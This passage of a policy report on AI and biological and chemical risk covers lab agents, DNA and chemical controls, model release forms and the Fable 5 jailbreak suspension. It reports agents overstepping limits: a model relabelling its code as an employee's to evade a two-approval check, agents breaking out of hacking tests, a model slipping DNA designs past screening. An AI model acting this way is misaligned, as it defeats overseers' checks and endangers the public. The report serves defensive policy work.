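The fourth failure is acting beyond the permitted scope. In nine of the 886 uses, Mythos 5 worked around a block when it should have stopped. In one case, a code change needed two approvals because an agent had written it. The model tried to relabel the work as an employee's so that it would need only one approval, but a permission check stopped it. A laboratory that requires two signatures for a hazardous step would have the same weakness if the agent could edit the record of who proposed the step.

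Agents went much further in several incidents in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while they were supposed to be isolated inside a test of their hacking abilities. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the test was scored. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5 and two of its other models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

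These incidents are strong evidence that agents can leave an environment their developers believe is closed, but much weaker evidence about laboratories. The agents were in hacking tests and could reach their targets over a network, whereas an agent in a laboratory also needs materials, suitable equipment and usually people to load it. The incidents don't show that an agent would try to make something dangerous or could succeed. They are most relevant to the parts of a laboratory that are software, such as ordering accounts, instrument computers and approval records.

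### What models know about laboratory safety

An agent needs to recognise a hazard to avoid it. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models with 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 realistic laboratory scenarios. The study appeared in a journal in January 2026, according to the blog post *Contextual Distraction* (2026).

The best model, GPT-4o, answered 86.55% of the text-only multiple-choice questions correctly. The models did worse when they had to identify the hazards in a scenario themselves, and none scored above 70%. They also did worse on chemistry and very cold liquids than on biology and physics. On average they scored about 70% on the most common hazards but only 53% on improper operation, which matters more for a system that runs the equipment.

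GPT-4o-mini scored highest on hazards, at 67.85%, partly because it listed more hazards and so had more chances to name the right ones. When Zhou and colleagues made every model list the same number, the larger GPT-4o did better. Giving models reference documents often made their answers worse, so a laboratory can't assume that giving an agent the safety manual will make it safe.

*LABSHIELD* (2026) tests 32 models that have to interpret what they see and plan physical actions. Some laboratory hazards, such as transparent glassware, can be hard to see. On average, the models scored 32% lower on open-ended questions about laboratory scenarios than on general multiple-choice questions. Open-ended questions are usually harder, so the laboratory setting may explain only part of the difference.

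The models tested in LabSafety Bench, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, are now old, and current ones may well score higher. But a high score would not be enough to justify letting an agent work unsupervised, because a model can identify a hazard and still proceed.

### Controls outside the agent

In a small experiment in Toronto, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, 2026) tested several of the necessary controls on a real instrument. They asked an agent to find the best way to make an organic dye. People prepared the samples, and the agent chose which to measure and interpreted the results. The agent could not operate the instrument directly. Separate software checked every request against limits that a researcher had approved.

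A laboratory can limit the materials, quantities and equipment an agent may use, and the number of experiments it may run. In Toronto, the limits covered the measurement method, the samples and the number of measurements. The agent attempted 465 actions through software, known as tool calls, and the checks blocked or delayed 12. One was an attempt to start measuring before the researcher had switched the agent on. Most of the others were repeated requests or conflicts over the instrument.

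These checks did not assess whether an experiment was chemically hazardous. The researcher also bypassed the approval step by editing the record directly to raise the limit from 20 measurements to 30. The reason was harmless, but an agent with access to that record could have done the same. Limits protect a laboratory only if the agent cannot change them and people can change them only through a recorded approval.

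Human approval before physical steps works best when people review a manageable number of decisions. Spending five minutes on each of GPT-5's 29,527 recipes would have taken a scientist about 2,460 hours, while spending 15 minutes on each of the 480 plates would have taken 120 hours. But only one plate in 240 was flawed after the software checks, and a reviewer who almost never finds a mistake may stop looking carefully. Software should therefore check the arithmetic every time, while people concentrate on unusual requests, such as a new material, a larger quantity or a change to the limits.

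Someone other than the agent also has to check the results, using the original instrument data. In Toronto, ordinary analysis software produced the same ranking of the main ingredients, and three chemists reviewed the agent's identification of the dye. The researchers then confirmed the identification by making a reference sample of the dye. A second copy of the same model would be a weaker check, because it could easily make the same mistakes.

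For similar reasons, the instruments and laboratory software should create the records, and the agent should not be able to edit them. The records should include each request, who approved it, what the equipment did and what it measured. Recording the agent's reasoning can also help investigators, but it can't replace a record of its actions. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was less reliable for monitoring than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

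The laboratory also needs a tested way to stop the agent. The Toronto system had an emergency stop that blocked new requests until a person released it, but Liu and colleagues never tried it during the experiment. Blocking new requests may not be enough in chemistry, because a reaction continues after the software stops. Cutting all the power could make matters worse if it turned off the cooling. Staff should decide in advance what a safe shutdown looks like for each process, practise it with harmless materials, and measure how long it takes. They should repeat the test after any change to the agent or the equipment.

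### A ladder of autonomy

The table sets out five levels of autonomy. Each level includes the safeguards of the levels below it. A cloud laboratory also has to check who its customers are, but it needs the safeguards in the table even when every customer is honest.

| Level | What the agent does | What people do | Safeguards added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Advice | Answers questions | Plan and carry out the work | The model's usual safeguards; a chemist checks the answers |
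| 2. Planning | Writes a complete plan | Approve the plan and carry it out | Separate calculation of quantities; a hazard assessment |
| 3. Measurement | Chooses measurements and interprets them | Set the limits and prepare the samples | Limits the agent can't change; records from the instruments; a tested stop |
| 4. Supervised production | Chooses what robots make | Load the materials and approve each batch | Fixed materials and maximum quantities; independent checks of the results |
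| 5. Unattended operation | Runs repeated rounds with nobody present | Set the limits, review the records and respond to alarms | Physical cut-offs; automatic pauses after unexpected results; no access to ordering accounts |

The Toronto dye shows how the requirements change from one level to the next. At the first level, a chemist might ask the agent which chemicals could turn the starting material into the dye. The agent might suggest one that reacts dangerously with something else in the mixture, but the chemist can reject it before starting the experiment.

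At the second level, the agent writes the whole plan. The Toronto agent proposed comparing six chemical treatments at four strengths each, with four controls, and chemists reviewed the design. A conversion error like GPT-5's is easiest to catch at this stage. A separate program can recalculate every amount, and a chemist can look for combinations that might overheat or release gas.

The actual experiment was at the third level. The longest period without a message from the researcher was almost eight and a half hours, during which the agent requested 13 measurements and analysed 16 results. It also noticed that two samples had probably not transferred properly. A mistake at this level could waste a sample or tie up the instrument, but could not start a new reaction.

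The limits also changed how the agent chose samples. Liu and colleagues later ran it on a simulated instrument that returned the stored results. When it could measure only some of the 28 samples, it typically reached the best one at around the seventh measurement, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. In the one run where it could measure all 28, it worked through them in sequence and reached the best one at the 21st. A tighter limit can therefore make an agent more selective, as well as reducing how many things can go wrong.

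At the fourth level, the agent would choose the next mixture and robots would make it. The Toronto team plans to try something similar, with either an operator or approved automation preparing the samples. The checks would then have to cover chemical hazards as well as access to the instrument. Each Toronto sample had a volume of 0.2 millilitres. A litre of the same mixture would be 5,000 times as much and would lose heat more slowly in proportion to the heat it produced, so approval to work with tiny samples should not allow an agent to scale up the same reaction.

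The GPT-5 experiment falls between the fourth and fifth levels. Robots made what the model designed, and software did most of the checking, but people still loaded the materials and controlled the list of ingredients. The review *Artificial intelligence and automation in enzyme engineering* describes a more automated facility, where agents read the state of the instruments and operate them. Three rounds of work there yielded an enzyme that made 37% fewer errors in DNA sequencing than a commercial one.

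Suppose the dye experiment ran at the fifth level and a mixture began to overheat overnight. A temperature sensor should cut the heating and keep the cooling on without waiting for the agent. It should also alert a person, who would decide whether the work could continue. Another review, *Cross-disciplinary perspectives on the potential for artificial intelligence across chemistry*, defines full automation as including resolving safety hazards without human involvement. That is a poor goal for an agent that may have caused the hazard, because it might also misjudge how to fix it.

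A laboratory should move an agent up one level only after testing it, with harmless materials, for each of the four failures. When the developer replaces the underlying model, the laboratory should return the agent to a lower level and repeat the tests, even if the new model scores higher on every benchmark. Experience with the old model is limited evidence of how the new one will behave.

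## Controls on DNA, chemicals and equipment

Someone who gets past an AI model's safeguards still needs DNA or chemicals, and equipment to work with them. A lack of knowledge used to stop many people before they got that far. According to the Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), language models can now give meaningful technical guidance at every stage of engineering a pathogen. Novices may still struggle to act on that guidance, as the 153-person laboratory trial suggests, but a lack of knowledge is a weaker barrier than it was.

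Physical controls therefore prevent more attacks as AI advice improves. In the earlier five-stage example, where one attempt in 20,000 succeeded, halving the chance of acquiring materials would prevent one attack per 40,000 attempts. If AI made the planning stage certain to succeed, the same control would prevent one attack per 20,000 attempts.

These controls also have to be ready before model safeguards fail. RAND found it cheap to strip the safeguards from open-weight models, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. The newest US rules on DNA orders take 340 days to phase in. SecureBio estimates that open models trail closed ones by four months. If that is right, a government that issued such rules when a closed model first showed a dangerous ability would finish phasing them in about seven months after open models had caught up.

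### How suppliers screen DNA orders

A researcher usually orders DNA by sending the sequence as text to a supplier, which makes the molecule and ships it. Synthesis screening happens before the supplier makes anything. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes how companies like his own do this screening.

Suppose the six-person virology group orders part of a gene from its respiratory virus. Software first compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. The supplier also checks who is ordering and whether the university and the laboratory exist.

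If the software finds a match, a person reviews the order. The reviewer asks what the group wants the DNA for and whether that fits its work, then decides whether to make the DNA. A virology laboratory developing a vaccine would have a good answer, but someone falsely claiming to be from a university might not, and the reviewer could call the university to check.

Finally, the supplier records the order and its decision. It can then compare new orders with the customer's earlier ones, and investigators can use the records to help trace DNA after an incident.

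Many suppliers follow a common screening protocol through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group. Gammack calls this largely an honour system. Screening costs money and delays some orders, so a company that skips it may win business from one that doesn't. That is why he and other suppliers have asked for regulation.

### Where dangerous orders could get through

The simplest gap in DNA screening is that some suppliers don't screen orders. Customers can also split an order among several companies, so that each sees only a piece that may look harmless. Benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the user's own laboratory, can remove the need for an outside supplier.

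The fourth gap is that software that looks for resemblance to known threats may miss a new sequence that does the same thing. In October 2025, a study in *Science* found in computer tests that some AI-redesigned protein sequences could pass the screening software then in use, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The researchers did not show that the designs would be dangerous, and before the study appeared, screening companies had distributed fixes that improved detection of redesigned proteins. Somebody still has to pay for further updates as design methods change.

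Screening and model safeguards can also fail together, because a model whose safeguards have failed could help a user evade screening. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 sometimes got its DNA designs past suppliers' checks. A developer that counts screening as an independent layer of protection should therefore test whether its own model weakens it.

Suppliers would have more information for judging an order if they knew how the design was made. In *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools*, Berke, Kilian and colleagues (2026) propose that design tools keep verifiable logs, which customers could submit with their orders. They want suppliers to try this voluntarily first. They also want policymakers to decide who would govern the system before anyone invests further in the technology, because institutions have limited capacity to review the logs and act on them.

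How much screening is enough? The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio has set targets for 2030, which Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, restate:

- more than 80% of companies selling synthetic DNA or benchtop machines screen both orders and customers;
- 90% of providers correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests;
- attackers can't easily find out which companies might let an order through;
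- legitimate customers can still get DNA cheaply and easily.

The third target matters because the first two leave gaps. Suppose 80% of suppliers screen orders, and each of those catches 90% of dangerous ones. An attacker who picked a supplier at random would get through 28% of the time. If the attacker tried three suppliers, the chance of getting through at least once would be 63%, but the chance of being caught at least once would be 98%. An attacker who knew which suppliers didn't screen would need only one order, so neither figure would apply. Catching an order also protects much less if the supplier refuses it without telling anyone.

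### Screening rules in December 2026

The United States is moving from voluntary to verified screening, though only for some buyers. An earlier federal standard required suppliers, starting on 13 October 2026, to check DNA sequences for dangerous functions as well as resemblance to known threats. Ram (2026) reported in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the promised guidance had still not appeared eleven days before that date.

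On 5 November, the White House issued a new DNA screening policy to replace its 2024 framework. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

To qualify, suppliers must verify their customers, have an approved screener check every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA), and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test the screeners. Approved screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI.

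A researcher who commits a violation can lose federal funding immediately and for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. These penalties give universities a strong reason to check what their laboratories buy, but give privately funded laboratories no reason to do so.

The table compares the new policy with the four gaps. NTI and three biosecurity specialists, Drew Endy, Kevin Esvelt and Gigi Gronvall, identified the remaining weaknesses. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report, includes the specialists' comments to *Science*.

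| Gap | What the US policy does | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers that don't screen | Requires federally funded buyers to use certified suppliers | Private buyers can use anyone |
| Split orders | Requires screening from 50 nucleotides and reports of flagged orders | Shorter pieces, especially from several suppliers |
| Benchtop machines | Requires new machines to refuse jobs that an approved screener has not authorised, with limited offline use | Machines already in laboratories; the policy only encourages trade-ins and buybacks |
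| Unfamiliar sequences | Has NIST maintain the list and the matching method, and test screeners | Predicting what an unfamiliar sequence does |

Endy considers the move to verification real progress, but doubts that NIST will get enough money for so much work in so little time. NTI notes that the policy makes NIST's duties depend on available funding, and that a future administration could change the policy. Gronvall adds that people can modify DNA without synthesizing it from scratch, which DNA screening cannot prevent.

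Congress could cover private buyers too. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January, would direct the Commerce Department to write screening regulations. NTI wants Congress to combine it with a House bill and cover every supplier, reseller and maker of benchtop machines that sells to US or foreign customers. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. California is considering its own law, but Gammack warns that buyers could easily get round a patchwork of state rules.

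The European Commission proposed compulsory checks on synthetic DNA sales in December 2025, as part of its Biotech Act. The proposal will not bind suppliers until the European Parliament and the member states agree on a final text. The British government published voluntary guidance in October 2024 that asks suppliers to screen orders and customers, and researchers to buy from suppliers that do.

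Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that US rules could lead foreign companies to adopt screening, even without a treaty, because they want to keep access to US customers. That incentive is strongest for companies with many American customers and absent for those with none. Hopkins also recommends aligning US rules with international standards, which would help suppliers comply with several countries' rules at once.

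### Chemicals: the treaty and its lists

Chemical controls have a stronger legal basis. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, binds 193 countries, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that they comply. The treaty sorts the chemicals it monitors into three lists, called schedules.

Schedule 1 contains chemicals with few or no peaceful uses, including sarin, and has the strictest limits. Schedule 2 covers toxic chemicals and precursors with some commercial uses. Schedule 3 covers those that industry uses in large quantities, such as phosgene, which was used as a weapon in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. Countries must declare certain activities involving these chemicals and accept inspections.

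The treaty's ban extends well beyond the chemicals listed in its schedules. It treats any toxic chemical as a weapon if someone intends to use it for a prohibited purpose, so a new nerve agent designed by AI would be illegal from the start. But routine declarations depend largely on the schedules, and a seller who checks orders only against a list would not notice an unlisted compound.

Adding chemicals to the lists is slow. After attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018, member countries took until November 2019 to agree to add chemicals of that type to Schedule 1. Urbina's drug-discovery model took only hours to propose its toxic molecules. Most such designs might be impossible to make or useless as weapons, but no committee could assess them one at a time. Listing whole families of related chemicals, as the schedules already do in places, covers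 more of them.

Precursor controls help because an unlisted weapon may still need a listed ingredient. The Australia Group, an informal group of governments, coordinates export controls on precursors and some equipment. Its members also apply "catch-all" rules, which require exporters to get permission to sell even unlisted items if they know the items are meant for a chemical weapon. These rules depend on sellers asking good questions. A bulk solvent order from a cosmetics company may be normal, but a new company with no factory should have to explain where the chemical will go and who will use it.

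The OPCW has started to examine AI as both a danger and a tool. It held a conference on the subject with Morocco in October 2024, and its Scientific Advisory Board has since formed a temporary working group on AI. For example, AI could help inspectors find unusual trade patterns or predict which unlisted chemicals deserve attention. Sellers and customs officers would still have to act on those warnings.

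### Contracts and cloud laboratories

Sellers of DNA, chemicals or equipment can use contracts to add checks that the law does not require. They can ask customers to name the final user, forbid resale without permission and require customers to report theft. A legitimate company risks its reputation and assets if it breaks these terms, but a fake company has neither to lose, so the seller has to establish who the customer is before relying on a signature.

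Cloud laboratories need the most thorough customer checks, because they provide the equipment and much of the practical skill as well as the materials. They also have an advantage over ordinary DNA and chemical suppliers because they can see the whole experiment, rather than just the sequence or quantity ordered.

Before opening an account for a customer, the laboratory can verify the customer's identity and institution and ask for a description of the project. It can then compare each request with that description and limit new customers to approved materials. It should apply a stricter check before any biological or chemical sample leaves the building, because it then loses control of the sample.

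Some customers will use AI agents to send requests, but the laboratory should still require a named person to be responsible for the account and confirm unusual requests with that person through a separate channel. For example, if a thief had used the virology student's stolen account to request work on an unrelated virus, a call to the professor would probably have exposed the theft.

Cloud laboratories can also hide customers from other suppliers. When a laboratory orders DNA for a customer's experiment, the DNA company may see only the name of a reputable laboratory. The DNA company's contract with the laboratory should require the laboratory to identify the customer.

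### RAND's layered strategy

In August, RAND (2026) published a strategy that combines physical controls with safeguards on AI and preparations for an outbreak, and identifies nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, the researchers assessed what different kinds of actor could do at each step towards a weapon, then considered how each measure would make those steps harder.

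They concentrated on events at least ten times as severe as COVID-19. In a RAND podcast (2026), lead author Steph Guerra compared events of that scale to the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed an estimated 50 to 100 million people. Measures suited to such events may be less useful against small attacks or chemical ones.

The table groups the nine measures by purpose and compares them with the available evidence.

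| Purpose | Measures | Actors mainly affected | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict dangerous information and AI tools | Three, including safeguards for open models and managed access | Individuals with few resources | Tests show what safeguards block; their effect on real attackers is a judgement |
| Screen orders and customers for biological materials | One | Individuals with few resources | Tests show what software detects; the number of attacks prevented is a judgement |
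| Detect misuse | Two: monitoring AI use and sharing warning signs | Capable groups that can get round access controls | Mostly reasoning about how attackers would behave |
| Deter attacks | Three: early warning, attribution and rapid response | States and well-funded groups | Historical cases and expert judgement |

Other experts have reached similar conclusions. Participants in discussions reported by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) favoured layered defences that include synthesis screening, but acknowledged that AI's contribution to biological capability is hard to measure. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* reports that 15 experts attended the second of RAND's related workshops with Helena. This agreement is useful for setting priorities, but it adds less than independent studies would because the experts draw on much the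 same limited evidence.

Guerra said in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology. RAND still wants governments to start now because some measures will take years to build. The slow start of DNA screening supports this, as the November policy came 15 months after the deadline set by a presidential order.

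### Pooling weak signals

An attacker might ask several models for help, approach several DNA companies and buy materials from other sellers. Each company would see something slightly odd that usually has an innocent explanation. RAND argues that the pattern becomes visible only if someone combines the companies' reports, which requires shared infrastructure no company can provide alone.

An invented example shows how much this could help. Suppose one customer in a million is an attacker, and each warning sign is 20 times as common among attackers as among honest customers. After one warning, the chance that the customer is an attacker is about one in 50,000, far too low to justify an investigation. After three independent warnings it is about one in 126, and after four about one in seven.

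This works only if the warnings are independent, as with one developer's successive checks, but a vaccine researcher may trigger the same alarm at every company. The body that receives the reports therefore needs to know about approved projects as well as alarms. It also needs a reliable way to tell when several accounts belong to the same person.

Companies may be reluctant to share their customers' confidential orders and prompts. They could send only flagged cases, with identities encoded so that the central body could match reports on the same customer without learning the name. Investigators could ask for the name once several reports matched. The US plan to send flagged DNA orders to federal authorities would provide part of such a system, but RAND's proposal also covers AI companies and other governments.

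### Why states need deterrence

A state can train its own specialists, build its own laboratories and make its own DNA. *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, an essay collection, therefore expects that states will be hard to stop with controls on materials or knowledge, and focuses on their incentives. RAND agrees that the aim should be to make an attack seem more damaging to the attacker and less likely to achieve anything.

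In simplified form, a state has reason to attack only if

$$\text{chance of success} \times \text{gain} > \text{chance of being identified} \times \text{cost of retaliation}$$

Early warning, vaccines and a rapid response help deter attacks by limiting what they achieve, and better attribution helps by making retaliation more likely. If an attacker's chance of being identified rose from 10% to 50%, the expected penalty from the same threat of retaliation would be five times as large.

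Attribution matters particularly because states would probably use biological weapons covertly, according to a workshop summary from the Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (CGSR, 2026). Participants thought most of the technology for detection and defence already existed, but governments had not yet combined it into a working system. They also expected AI to help attribute attacks and develop treatments quickly.

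Attribution can be hard. When anthrax killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, officials blamed contaminated meat. Investigators later found that the cases lay in a line downwind of a military plant, which pointed to an accidental release. That evidence was convincing but came too late to influence how other countries responded at the time.

Deterrence works only on leaders who expect to be identified and who care about the consequences. It offers little protection against a group that wants to cause as many deaths as possible and doesn't expect to survive. Denying such a group access to materials is still important, even if it has money and skilled members, because every extra purchase or failed order gives investigators another chance to notice it.

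## Choosing a form of release, and who can enforce it

Screening, reporting and deterrence are needed less when few people can get an unguarded model that would help with a weapon. The form in which developers release their models largely determines how many people can get one. It also determines whether anyone can correct a mistake after release.

### Five forms of release

A developer can use a model only internally, share it with vetted partners, give the public a restricted version, offer it publicly with ordinary safeguards, or publish its weights.

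| Form of release | What the developer can monitor | What it can change | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | All use, if it keeps records of its own staff and agents | Everything | The whole model, unless someone has stolen the weights |
| Vetted partners | Most use, within the limits of each contract | Safeguards and terms for each partner | Access for one partner or all of them |
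| Restricted public version | Requests and accounts | Which subjects it blocks or reroutes | Access for everyone, but not answers already given |
| General hosted release | Requests and accounts | Safeguards, including new restrictions | The same as for a restricted version |
| Open weights | Nothing that people run on their own computers | Future versions only | Nothing that people have already downloaded |

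A model that is kept internal can still cause harm. Commey (2026) notes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that OpenAI traced the July break-in at Hugging Face mainly to an internal research model running with reduced safeguards.

Developers can also move from one form of release to another. OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, 264 days after announcing it. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, opened hosted access to its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. Eleven days might be long enough for users to find a common jailbreak, but it is far too short for a trial with human participants. Because a developer can loosen restrictions later but can never take back published weights, doubt about a model's biological abilities is a reason to start with a more restricted form.

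### One model in two forms

Anthropic used two forms of release at once for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which share the same weights. In April 2026 it had given an earlier model, Mythos Preview, only to a small group of partners, made up of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. It said it hoped to offer similar abilities to everyone once its safeguards were strong enough. On 9 June it released Fable 5 to the public with those safeguards, and Mythos 5 to the existing partners without the cyber safeguards.

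Anthropic planned a third combination for biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber safeguards. An approved virologist would then get help with viruses but not with hacking. Splitting permissions by subject limits what a thief could do with a stolen account.

On average, the public lost little capability. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions never triggered a fallback to the weaker model, and in those sessions Fable 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5. Biologists lost more, because most of their requests did trigger a fallback.

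Anthropic restricted so much biology because it worried that well-resourced groups would use the model for very risky research, and because it had found that models were getting better at real scientific tasks. Its older classifiers, which blocked a narrow set of questions about bioweapons, might no longer be enough.

An obvious weakness of this arrangement is that both versions have the same weights, so someone who could get past all of Fable 5's safeguards would have Mythos 5. Outside testers in a bug bounty spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour. However, Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

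Anthropic has kept the two-version approach. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes the same split for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September, and the current models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are split the same way.

### The June 2026 suspension

Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June and covered foreign nationals inside and outside the country, including the company's own employees. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern. SecureBio says the company reportedly had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone and kept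 its other models running.

The order followed a report from a partner that had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identifies the partner as Amazon. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration.

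Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the comparison was the right one because a jailbreak adds little danger if it unlocks only what people can already get elsewhere. The company also trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but produced more false positives for ordinary programmers.

Access came back in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" but kept its restrictions on Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026). The partners were more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government cleared the version with fewer safeguards first, which suggests that it trusted the vetting of users more than it trusted the classifiers. On 30 June it lifted the remaining controls, and Anthropic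 restored Fable 5 the next day.

Frenkel and Swanson report in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s most powerful AI models* that the government attached conditions, and that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with officials on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department kept the right to reconsider its decision. Anthropic separately promised designated officials early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, so they could test the models and their safeguards before broad release.

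OpenAI also delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited access to a small group of vetted partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the need for extensive testing but objected to "the government picking the customers", according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*.

The June order concerned hacking. A similar dispute over biology would be harder to settle in two weeks, because laboratory trials take much longer. Officials would have to keep the model offline for months or decide without their results.

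A common way to rate jailbreaks would help with part of this problem. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of harmful task it works for, how much effort an attack would still require, and how easily other people could find it. The draft is for cybersecurity, and Amazon's technique would score low on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools. In biology, the measure of remaining effort would need the most revision, since much of that effort is physical work that the model's developer never sees.

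### How close open models are to the frontier

The government could suspend Fable 5 because Anthropic hosted it, but nobody can suspend an open-weight model once it has been released. Open-weight models are now close behind the frontier. RAND tested several in 2026 and found their biology capabilities quite comparable to those of frontier models. It also judged that many capable actors could cheaply remove the safeguards.

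An earlier comparison had a similar result. Before its release in August 2025, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier model on a test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) adds that leading Chinese open models performed about as well, and that the best models were within five points of the estimated score for human experts. Scores this close together near the top of a test may also mean that the test was too easy to reveal differences between the models.

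Estimates of the lag between open and closed models depend on what is measured. SecureBio's estimate of four months is for general capability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), drawing on an earlier estimate, gives only "several months". According to Commey, Britain's AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that the best open models matched the performance on cyber tasks of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months in 2025. None of these figures measures how long open models take to match the practical help that closed models can give a novice in a laboratory.

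A model with published weights can still be too large for a lone novice to run at home. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 specialised processors. But a company or criminal group with enough hardware could host an altered copy for many people, and developers often make smaller versions that run on ordinary machines.

### Whether safeguards can survive release

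A model's refusals are cheap to remove once its weights are public. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites researchers who removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200 of computing. Refusals can also weaken by accident when someone trains a model on harmless data for a legitimate purpose.

Filtering the training data offers better protection. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered text relevant to biological threats out of a dataset, then trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models on it from scratch. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, far more than models with safeguards added afterwards, and showed no measurable loss of performance on unrelated subjects. They could still use dangerous information if a user or search tool put it in the prompt.

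Ten thousand training steps are less of an obstacle than they sound. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. An attacker also needs suitable text to train on, and someone who can find and recognise it already has some expertise. Researchers still need to repeat the filtering result at the scale of current models.

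Before releasing an open model, a developer should test a version with the refusals removed and with further training on relevant biology, because people can make these changes after release. Few developers do. *Open Technical Problems* found that gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported this kind of test. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four of the paper's proposed evaluation standards, and most met none.

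A developer that follows this advice will sometimes find that the altered model crosses a threshold the original did not. It should then base its decision on the altered model, since that is what an attacker would use. Good classifiers can offset the risk from a hosted model's dangerous knowledge, but they provide almost no protection once the weights are public.

### Who is delayed when a developer withholds

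Withholding a model protects people only if it delays someone dangerous. Commey compares four policies: controlled access through the developer, early access for selected defenders followed by open weights, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions.

Sophisticated adversaries may steal a similar model, build one or use a foreign one. Defenders, such as small organisations without much money, may also find a substitute eventually. In Commey's model, each group finds one at a constant average rate, λ. If a model has usefulness *q* to a group, then after *t* years

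$$\text{chance the group already has a substitute} = 1 - e^{-\lambda t}$$

$$\text{capability that release adds} = q\,e^{-\lambda t}$$

The table shows what these formulas give after one year, using Commey's illustrative rates. He assumes that opportunistic attackers, who act only when a tool is easy to get, would find almost no substitutes on their own.

| Group | Rate per year | Already has a substitute after one year | Share of the model's usefulness that release adds |
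|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 61% | 39% |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 50% | 50% |
| Opportunistic attackers | About 0 | About 0% | About 100% |

Release therefore helps defenders more than sophisticated adversaries in this example, but it helps opportunists most of all. To rank the policies, Commey adds up benefits and harms over time:

$$W = \int_0^\infty e^{-\rho t}\,[\,b(t) - H(t)\,]\,dt - I$$

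Here *b* is the yearly benefit of access and *H* the expected yearly harm. Harm rises when adversaries' capabilities pull ahead of defenders' and when more opportunists misuse the model. The discount rate ρ gives less weight to later years. *I* is the one-off expected loss from being unable to recall the model.

| Policy | Welfare with Commey's main assumptions | Share of 2,048 sets of assumptions where it does best |
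|---|---|---|
| Defenders first, then open weights | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

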